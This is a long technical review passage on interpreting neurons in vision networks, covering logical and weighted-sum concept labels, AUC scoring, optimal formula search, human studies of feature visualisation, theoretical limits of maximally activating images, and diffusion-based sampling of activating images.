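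These experiments are stronger evidence than the IoU because they change the picture and test a prediction. But they cover only a few chosen cases, and blue water affects many neurons at once. Holding the water neuron at its original activation while colouring the water would show how much of the change depends on that neuron.

### Weaker activations

The mask contains only the strongest 0.5% of activations, so the formula doesn't describe weaker activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means and searched for a separate three-concept formula in each. A quick estimate of the highest IoU a formula could reach let the search skip most candidates, which cut the time per formula from about an hour to less than two minutes.

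Some neurons became more specific as their activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. A different neuron had unrelated labels in different activation ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of neurons polysemantic over the full range of activations, far more than the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the strongest activations. Part of the increase is expected, because a neuron now counts as having related meanings only if all five formulas fit together. Both figures also depend on personal judgement.

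In the lowest range, 93% of the labels were lists such as "black OR blue OR grey". An untrained network got the same kind of label in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues regard these as defaults that the search returns when activations have no particular meaning. The lowest range still had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, so they overlap a good deal whatever the neuron detects. A high IoU therefore doesn't guarantee a good label, and scores for different ranges aren't comparable.

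La Rosa and colleagues also tested labels by hiding every pixel in a picture that didn't satisfy the formula. They then measured how similar the neuron's activations were to those for the full picture, where 1 means an unchanged pattern. Single concepts averaged 0.62 and three-concept formulas 0.57, although the formulas had a higher IoU (0.08 against 0.05). The scores varied widely between neurons, but they are no evidence that the longer labels captured more of what drives the activation.

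Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a neuron's weaker activations affect the network's performance. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed for every picture. On average, the 0.2% of pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. A correct description of a neuron's strongest activations can therefore miss most of its effect on the network.

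They therefore replaced logic with a weighted sum:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x)

Here P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that picture x contains concept cᵢ, wᵢ is the concept's weight, and s(x) is the predicted activation. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression selects at most ten concepts and their weights. For neuron 136, which fires strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dogs, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The weights can express this difference in strength, while "snow OR dog" treats snow and dogs alike.

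To test a description, Oikarinen and Weng used it to predict activations for new pictures. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's single concepts. A correlation of 0.38 still accounts for only about 14% of the variation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect, the sums scored 0.07 and the older methods at most about 0.02.

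Oikarinen and Weng mainly compared their sums with methods that give a neuron one label or short description, so their results don't show that sums work better than logical formulas. They prefer sums because sums preserve the strength of an activation and are quicker to find. They also object that five formulas with three concepts each are hard to read. But a plain sum can't express that a neuron responds only when two things appear together. Their sums also describe the whole picture and don't record where things are in it.

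### Scoring by rank and testing on new pictures

Network Dissection and its extension to logical formulas need outlines of every object, which take a lot of work to draw. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only a list of the concepts in each picture. INVERT searches for formulas in much the same way, but scores them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a random picture satisfying the formula activates the neuron more than a random picture that doesn't.

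Suppose two pictures of trucks give activations of 5 and 2, and three other pictures give 3, 1 and 0. There are six ways to pair a truck picture with one of the others, and the truck has the higher activation in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC needs no threshold because it uses the rank of every activation.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on class neurons, whose correct labels are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87% of the neurons, while Network Dissection found it for about 19%. In two networks trained to outline objects, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. Outlines seem to work well when a neuron's activation follows an object's shape, which isn't necessary for classification.

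AUC has its own bias, which favours narrow labels. If a neuron fires equally for 100 dog breeds and for none of ImageNet's other 900 classes, the label "husky" gets an AUC of about 0.95, because nearly all pictures without a husky contain no dog. IoU computed over whole pictures would give the same label only 0.01, because huskies make up one hundredth of the pictures that activate the neuron.

INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of pictures that a label must cover. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of pictures. A broader label, built from public transport and motor vehicles but excluding cars, had an AUC of 0.82 and covered 1.6%. The two labels describe the neuron rather differently, and the choice between them depends on the minimum the user sets.

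AUC also has a standard significance test, which helps to reject labels that match by chance. But the search picks the best of many formulas, and the best of many random guesses can look significant, so the p-value needs to be interpreted carefully.

All these scores depend on the pictures in a dataset. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) instead used an image generator to draw new pictures from a neuron's label, then compared how strongly the neuron responded to these and to control pictures. They found significant differences in quality between labelling methods. Generated pictures could also help with the ambiguity of OR, because each term can be drawn separately to see whether it activates the neuron without the others. But a generator asked for a river will probably add trees, so a thing can still be confused with its surroundings.

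### The best possible formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops any combination outside the current shortlist, even if adding one more concept would have given it the highest IoU. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU. For every partial formula, it calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. If one partial formula's highest possible IoU is below the IoU that another is guaranteed to reach, the search discards the first and all its extensions. With the annotations used by Mu and Andreas, this took about 1.6 hours per neuron, roughly the same as ordinary beam search.

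When formulas were allowed three concepts, a beam search that kept five candidates returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Some of these pairs of formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they joined the concepts. Where the two searches disagreed in the ResNet, the optimal search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

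Such a small gain can still change the interpretation of a neuron. For neuron 39, beam search gave "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044, which suggests bedding. The optimal formula was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with an IoU of 0.047, which suggests something else, perhaps flat areas of a single colour. Mu and Andreas had already found the optimal formula with their wider beam of ten, so the share of misses for a beam of five may overstate how often their search missed the best formula. For neuron 30, though, the wider beam also missed the best formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior".

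Changing the order of the operators can change a formula's meaning without changing its score. Beam search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, though the dataset has no such images to support this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers. As La Rosa and Gilpin point out, the optimal formula is the one that best overlaps with the activations, which doesn't make it the easiest to understand. When formulas with different meanings score almost the same, finding the highest-scoring one doesn't settle what the neuron detects.

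### Formulas compared with optimised images

A formula is easy to calculate for every neuron in a layer, and it comes with a score, but it can only use a fixed vocabulary of concepts. An optimised image doesn't have this limit. If a neuron detects vertical rails and the vocabulary has no word for them, the formula has to list cradles, buses and fire escapes, while the optimised image can show the rails. However, a person has to recognise the rails in the image, and someone who expects a cradle may see one instead.

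Formulas can express exceptions much more easily than optimised images can. An optimised image for the swimming-hole neuron might well show green or brown water, but a viewer would have little reason to suspect that blue water doesn't activate it. "AND NOT blue" makes that explicit, and it led to a successful prediction. The phrase means only that blue pixels seldom fall inside the mask, so it doesn't show that a detector for blue inhibits the neuron.

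Optimisation can often separate things that usually occur together, such as aeroplanes and sky. Formulas can't do this easily because they rely on real photographs. However, separate formulas or a weighted sum can describe the weaker responses that an optimised image usually leaves out.

Neither method shows how the network computes the response. The label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" combines three concepts that people chose, but the network may have no separate detectors for water, rivers or blue. Mu and Andreas studied only the last convolutional layer and left open how earlier layers form and combine such concepts. One way to find out would be to label the neurons in the layer below and check whether those labelled "blue" have negative weights into the water neuron.

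## Tests of whether optimised images reveal what drives a neuron

A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" comes with a score, but an optimised image does not. For years, researchers judged these images mainly by whether they looked meaningful. The case for relying on them is an argument from *Feature Visualization*:

1. The optimisation puts things into the image because they raise the neuron's activation.
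2. The image therefore shows what causes the neuron to fire, and not what merely tends to accompany the cause.
3. So a person who has seen the image can predict how the neuron will respond to other pictures.

The contents of an optimised image are mostly there because they excite the neuron, though some details come from the regulariser or the starting noise. But the image can excite the neuron through a path in the network that photographs seldom activate, in which case it shows something that rarely drives the neuron in practice. Even a correct picture of what excites a neuron most doesn't show whether the neuron needs all of it or only part, as with the conjunction and union neurons in the opening section. The conclusion that people can use these images to predict the neuron's responses is the easiest part of the argument to test.

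### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. One was among the ImageNet photographs that activated the channel most and the other was among those that activated it least, which made the task as easy as possible. The reference images were either photographs or optimised images made with the recipe and diversity term from *Feature Visualization*.

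Ten people who knew convolutional networks did this for 45 channels. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, participants answered correctly 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. The result for photographs hardly changed, but the result for optimised images fell by ten points, so the first experiment's 82% may be too high. Experts did no better than laypeople. Using channels chosen for their clear images did not help much either, although the first experiment included only nine such channels out of 45.

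These results show that optimised images contain useful information about a neuron, but less than photographs do. They don't refute the claim about causes, because people can also do well on the task by knowing what correlates with the neuron's response. If most birds in the dataset sit on branches, someone who wrongly concludes from the reference photographs that a bird neuron detects branches will still usually pick the right photograph. An optimised image that shows only the bird doesn't provide the branch as a clue. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict responses to natural pictures. That is reasonable for many uses, but it doesn't settle whether optimised images are better at showing that the neuron responds to the bird rather than the branch.

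### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, directly tested whether optimised images reveal what drives a neuron. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and covered a different area of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If the channel responds to a bird in the photograph, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the bird is still visible.

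They recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 250 who had passed attention checks, 50 in each of five groups. All the groups were tested on the same 18 channels, but each saw a different kind of reference image, or none. Accuracy was 60% without reference images and 67% with optimised ones. It was between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch.

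Optimised images therefore gave no measurable advantage on the task for which they should have been best suited. They also did little better than choosing the copy in which the most prominent object was less covered, a rule that needs no reference images and was right 63% of the time.

However, the task may have been too hard for any explanation to help much. Two of the researchers who designed it did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants. The blurred photographs also suggest this, since they showed people exactly which patch mattered in other pictures and still didn't help. In some trials, the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size also can't cover a bird and leave the branch visible if the two overlap. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for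 optimised images, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had developed the recipe. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some of the networks had been trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

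Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than InceptionV1. One reason to expect larger networks to do better was that they have more neurons, so they might not need superposition, the storing of several concepts in each neuron.

Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network, and tended to help less for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately. This may reflect the recipe as much as the networks, because researchers had tuned most of its settings on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples did better with optimised images than every other network except InceptionV1.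 That fits with noise being part of the problem, since imperceptible patterns have fewer ways to raise an activation in such a network.

The high scores also depended on using extreme photographs. For two networks, the researchers took the strongly activating test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and made an equally mild change at the bottom. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to 50% when they were optimised images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than 99% of the others do. So even people who could recognise a neuron's most activating pictures often couldn't predict its response to pictures that activated it only slightly less.

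Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could still use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong photograph.

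This matters when comparing networks. The ResNet had originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet and 27 for the transformer and so reverses their order. But subtraction is not the only possible correction. Suppose that people understand a share u of the units and always answer those correctly, and otherwise do only as well as the baseline b. The accuracy is then

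accuracy = u + (1 − u) b

which gives u = 0.57 for both networks. The safest conclusion is that this task did not reveal a difference between them.

Cost also limits such experiments. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task by replacing human judgement with a measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues reported that the automated scores correlate with human ones, and that networks differ mainly in how many very hard units they have, which they linked to superposition. The human experiments averaged over small samples of units, which can easily miss these very hard ones.

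### Whether the task is fair to neurons with several facets

If a neuron for shops responds to both shopfronts and shelves, an optimised image of a shopfront is correct but doesn't help someone recognise that a photograph of shelves also activates the neuron. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose a neuron has three equally common facets. A person who has seen the relevant facet chooses correctly 95% of the time, and a person who hasn't seen it guesses.

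| References | Chance that they include the relevant facet | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 33% | 65% |
| Nine photographs, drawn at random from all facets | 97% | 94% |
| Nine optimised images, all of the same facet | 33% | 65% |

The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues had a similar pattern. Given a single strongly activating reference image, people scored 73% if it was a photograph and 64% if it was optimised. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, the scores were 91% and 72%. The additional images raised scores by 18 points for photographs but only 8 for optimised images, as we would expect if the optimised images covered fewer facets despite the diversity term. The researchers also noticed that difficult channels often had varied reference images.

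However, facets can't easily explain the nine-point gap when participants saw only one reference image, because a single photograph also shows only one facet. Optimised images must have another disadvantage, such as being unfamiliar or hard to make out. Some participants called them exhausting to understand.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection to their harder task, that it would be unfair if a neuron's strongest activations came from one kind of picture and its slightly weaker ones from another, because people would be shown the first kind and tested on the second. They found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak rather than separate ones, and concluded that the harder test photographs probably reflected the same behaviour. But a single peak doesn't rule out several facets, because if cats and cars produce the same range of activations, their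 distributions overlap and look like one.

If people do badly on the task because an optimised image omits some of a neuron's facets, that counts against the claim that optimised images let people predict a neuron's responses, since the neuron responds to those facets too. It doesn't show that the image misrepresents the facet it does contain. To test that, researchers could sort the test photographs by facet and report accuracy separately for those that match the optimised image.

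### Pointing at sparse features and describing them

Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested features that were important for the networks' classifications. For each feature, participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it fired in those photographs. Participants then either clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph or described the feature in words, instead of choosing between two photographs. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

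To score a click, the researchers compared the heatmap's value at that point with its values elsewhere. If p is the share of the heatmap with lower values than the chosen point, and m is the share with values below the average, then a click above the average scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m) / (1 − m)

A click on the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. If 60% of the heatmap's values are below average and the clicked value is higher than 90% of all values, the score is 0.875. This scoring makes features that fire in one small spot more comparable with those that fire over a large area.

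| Network | Training | Median click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The click scores here run from 0 to 100, with 50 for chance. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. ViT-B scored higher on both measures than all four networks trained without class labels, which are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest scores in the table. A feature can therefore seem clear to people who have misunderstood it, which is a reason for caution about judging optimised images by eye.

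Features that fired in small areas tended to be easier to interpret, while a network's accuracy on other tasks made no clear difference. These patterns are tentative because the study covered only six networks. It is also unclear how much the optimised images contributed, because every participant saw them together with photographs and heatmaps.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether a computer could score sparse features instead, and tested their method on a small group of people. Their program divides photographs into 16 patches and captions each one. A language model reads the captions for five photographs along with the feature's activation in each patch, proposes a concept, and uses it to predict the activations in ten other photographs. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.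 Average scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

In the human version, 21 people did the same task for two features, using real photographs instead of captions, and 16 gave usable answers. Most correctly identified the concepts, branches and water. But their predictions of how strongly each patch would activate the feature had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual activations, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Two features are too few for general conclusions, but the result is a reason for caution about the last step of the causal argument, because people could name what a feature responds to and still predict its activations only moderately well.

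The program's score also conflicted with other measures of interpretability. In the last layer of a DINOv2 network, sparse features scored higher than the original neurons on predictability (0.35 against 0.28). But they scored lower (0.050 against 0.060) on a "monosemanticity score", which measures how alike a unit's images are.

Part of this disagreement may come from the monosemanticity score itself. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it as

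M = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} aᵢ aⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where n is the number of images, aᵢ is the activation for image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j. The sum includes all pairs of images, even those for which the feature is silent. A feature that fires fully for 1% of images, all practically identical, gets only about 0.0001. One that fires fully for half of all images, with an average similarity of 0.2, gets about 0.05. The score therefore favours units that fire often. It also penalises facets, since shopfronts and shelves look different even if people find the shop feature easy to predict.

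### The paths of photographs and optimised images

The experiments with people can't show why optimised images help less than photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for a reason inside the network. If an optimised image for the "cat" neuron shows what makes that neuron fire for photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate similar neurons in earlier layers.

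They tested this on class neurons of InceptionV1, whose correct meaning is known from the training labels. They chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared activations in every layer by rank correlation, which measures whether two images activate the same neurons most. They then put the result on a scale between two baselines:

r = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

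Here s_opt is the average correlation between photographs of a class and its optimised images, s_same is the correlation between different photographs of the same class, and s_diff is that between photographs of different classes. For cats, a value of 1 means that the optimised images resemble cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble one another, and a value of 0 means that the optimised images resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of aeroplanes do.

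| Part of InceptionV1 | Similarity r |
|---|---|
| First two thirds of the layers | about 0 |
| Last third | rising above 0 |

Other measures of correlation gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in simple features such as colours and edges, but they argue that it should resemble photographs in the middle and later layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

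This is a serious problem for the idea that an optimised image shows what usually activates a neuron. The "cat" neuron evidently fires for the optimised image partly because of a different mixture of earlier neurons than for photographs. A researcher who used the image to guess which earlier neurons matter for photographs could easily choose the wrong ones.

The general conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, though. The test covers only class neurons, which come at the end of the network. An image optimised for a curve detector passes through far fewer layers before reaching it, so there are fewer places where its processing could differ from that of a natural image. The two baselines can also be close, particularly if a layer contains little information about class. Geirhos and colleagues excluded layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, but at a difference of 0.02,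 an error of 0.01 in s_opt still changes r by 0.5. The comparison also treats each position in the image separately. If an optimised image contains the right cat parts in unusual places, the same channels may fire at different positions, and the correlation will be low. Repeating the test with each channel's average activation would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

More realistic optimised images might take paths through the network closer to those of photographs, and researchers can now apply the same test to newer methods of making them. Passing the test would not prove that an image is a good explanation, because photographs that strongly activate a neuron pass almost automatically, even if they mislead people about what activates it.

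Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper examines when an optimised image guarantees that someone can predict a neuron's activation. It treats the neuron as a function f that maps every image to a number between 0 and 1. The person knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, x_max and x_min, and the values of those activations, f_max and f_min. This assumption is generous, because in practice optimisation finds these images only approximately.

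A person who knows only a neuron's maximum and minimum activations can guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for any image and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error. For every function and every method, there is another function with the same two images that activate it most and least, for which the method's largest error is at least half the range.

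The proof uses two neurons whose activations match at x_min and x_max but differ in between. On the path from x_min to x_max, the first neuron stays at its lowest activation until just before the end, while the second rises to its highest activation almost immediately. Halfway along, the first gives f_min and the second gives f_max, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

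Stronger assumptions about the function help less than one might expect:

| What the person knows about the function | Guaranteed to predict the activation well? | Guaranteed to tell whether it is nearer the highest or lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, as in a ReLU network | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as inputs increase | No | No |
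| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for weighted sums is the most surprising, and an example with two pixels shows why it holds. Let

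f(x) = w x₁ + (1 − w)(1 − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of the pixels, from 0 to 1, and w is a number between 0 and 1. The activation is always highest, at 1, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest, at 0, when the colours are reversed. So the two extreme images are the same for every w. But if both pixels are white, the activation is w. It is 0.99 for a neuron that depends almost entirely on the first pixel and 0.01 for one that depends almost entirely on the second. The extreme images show in which direction each pixel matters, but not how much.

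These theorems concern guarantees and don't establish how often optimised images mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but it is an open problem whether ordinary training tends to produce them. The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment is consistent with the theorems, because people's guesses can be right for the neurons that training usually produces even though other neurons could have the same optimised images.

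The theorems do not favour photographs over optimised images either. Two functions can agree on their top five or ten photographs and still differ on similar pictures, so Geirhos and colleagues expect the result to extend to dataset examples.

The theory suggests that simpler neurons should be easier to interpret, and there is some evidence for this. Geirhos and colleagues started from photographs that strongly activated a neuron and measured how much the direction of the gradient changed as they optimised the photographs further. For a perfectly linear neuron, it would not change. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, larger changes tended to go with lower accuracy in the human experiments (correlation −0.36). This modest relationship suggests that researchers could identify some of the less trustworthy images without testing them on people.

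### Optimised images as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that they never meant an optimised image to be enough. *Feature Visualization* states that the technique alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and presents it as one tool among several. On this view, the image suggests what a neuron might detect, and the researcher then checks the idea with dataset examples, synthetic pictures and weights. The best example is the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using optimised images to explore but not to confirm.

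This reply is a good answer to the theorems, because drawn curves and covered photographs provide the information that the extreme images lack. But it gives up the last step of the original argument, since the prediction now depends on the later checks. It also works only for claims that someone has checked. There was less evidence for dog heads and cars than for curves, so the doubts about optimised images matter more in those cases.

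The human experiments provide little evidence on whether optimised images are good at suggesting hypotheses. The closest test was the mixed condition in the covering experiment, where people saw five photographs and four optimised images and did no better than with either kind alone. But they typically answered each trial in less than ten seconds and couldn't test their ideas. Researchers who study a neuron for days may benefit from an unexpected detail, such as the word "Imbewu" in the image for CLIP's South African neuron. A fairer experiment would give one group photographs and another group photographs and optimised images, let both groups request new pictures and see the neuron's activations, and compare how well their final descriptions predict the neuron's responses.

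## Sampling many images for one feature of DINOv3

The image that most excites a neuron often looks unnatural and usually shows only one facet. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Guancheng Zhou and colleagues propose instead drawing many images from a distribution that favours high activations but otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images. They drew the images with a diffusion model and tested the method on sparse features of DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. Their work follows a decade of attempts to make optimised images look more natural.

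### Generators, phases and prompts

In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Alexey Dosovitskiy and others added a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. They adjusted the list instead of the pixels, so the search stayed among fairly natural images. In *Diffexplainer* (2024), Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues object that such a generator can only produce images like those it was trained on. For the "bee" neuron of an early ImageNet network, the generator drew bees, while the *Diffexplainer* method drew flowers with no bee. This suggests that the network partly relies on flowers, which a generator that always draws a bee would hide.

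Fel and colleagues avoided learned models for a similar reason. Their method, MACO, optimises only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Six other classifiers assigned the images it made for a ResNet to the intended class 82 to 97% of the time, compared with 20 to 64% for the older Fourier recipe. In a study with 174 people, MACO's images helped participants predict activations, while the older recipe's did not help significantly. But more natural images activated the neurons less. In a vision transformer, the average class score was 5.1 with the full method and 11.7 without its random crops and noise. MACO also still searches for a single best image.

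*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches distributions of activations instead of maximising an activation. It collects reference photographs, then adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the photographs. To compare a channel, it sorts the channel's values. If the photographs typically give 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions and the optimised image gives 5 everywhere, the method lowers three of the four values. This discourages the repeated patterns that other methods produce. For intermediate neurons, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance, so that grass behind an animal has little effect on the result.

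CLIP recognised the class in 67% of VITAL's images for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. Participants in a study of 58 people also found VITAL's images clearer. However, the references for a class neuron are photographs of that class, so they already show much of what the visualisation is meant to reveal. VITAL also averages the sorted activations of all the references, which could blend facets.

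In DiffExplainer, Pennisi and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They optimise the numbers that represent the prompt, with fresh noise at every step, so one optimised prompt can produce many different images. They report that the result depends on the random start and is sometimes unclear. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) restrict the prompt to real words, which a language model fills into the blanks of a sentence. The 100 people in their study favoured DEXTER's images for meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour.

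Both methods can produce only images that a prompt can describe, so they suit named classes better than hidden features, which may respond to patterns nobody has a word for. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to detect wings, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This result covers only one feature, and they found the optimisation unstable.

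### The distribution closest to natural images

Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. Zhou and colleagues want a distribution q whose average activation reaches a target m. Many distributions do, including one that returns the same extreme image every time. They therefore choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p:

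KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

The KL divergence is zero if q and p are identical, and it grows as q concentrates on images that are rare under p. To find the minimum, we add a multiplier β for the target and another, λ, to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each q(x) to zero gives

log(q(x) / p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + λ = 0

and therefore

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The number β is the strength of the pull towards high activations. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary natural images, and a higher target requires a larger β. Two images with the same activation keep the relative frequency they had under p.

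An invented example shows what this means for facets. Facet A makes up 9% of natural images and activates the feature at 6. Facet B makes up 1% and activates it at 7. The other 90% do not activate it. The ratio of A to B among the samples is

0.09 e^(6β) / (0.01 e^(7β)) = 9e^(−β)

| β | Average activation | Facet A | Facet B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 59% | 11% | 30% |
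| 1 | 6.1 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 6.5 | 50% | 50% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 6.9 | 6% | 94% | almost 0% |

The two facets are equally common at β = ln 9. As β grows further, only B remains. This is what activation maximisation shows, even though A is nine times as common in natural images. A small sample can also miss A. At β = 5, four images have a 79% chance of showing only B. Someone looking for facets should therefore draw many images at several values of β.

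If photographs are instead chosen above a fixed activation, a cutoff of 5 keeps A and B in their natural proportions, nine to one, while a cutoff of 6.5 removes A completely. Zhou and colleagues object to such jumps, and to the way images tend to crowd just above a cutoff. When they raised the target average from 7 to 7.08 in a toy problem with points on a plane, the distribution with a cutoff changed by 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distribution from their method changed by 0.019.

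They also prove that their distribution is at least as close to p in KL divergence as a cutoff with the same average activation. This follows almost directly from defining their distribution as the closest one, so the proof doesn't show that KL divergence measures what people can understand. Someone who wants to know what usually activates the feature may prefer the cutoff of 5, because it preserves the natural proportions.

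Their argument against relying on a single best image is stronger. If 100 independent values are each drawn from a standard bell curve, the most probable point has every value at zero, but samples typically lie at a distance of about 10 from it. The chance that a sample lies within 5 of it is less than one in a million. The most probable image can likewise be very different from a typical one, even if the regulariser describes natural images well.

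### Drawing the samples

Nobody can write down the probability of every natural image, so a diffusion model takes the place of p. The model learns to estimate clean photographs from copies with different amounts of noise added. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates a clean image, moves slightly towards it and adds a little fresh noise, so different noise leads to different images.

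Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, adds one operation to each step. It runs the estimated clean image through DINOv3, measures the feature's activation and nudges the noisy image in the direction that would raise it:

xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢ β ∇s(x̂₀)

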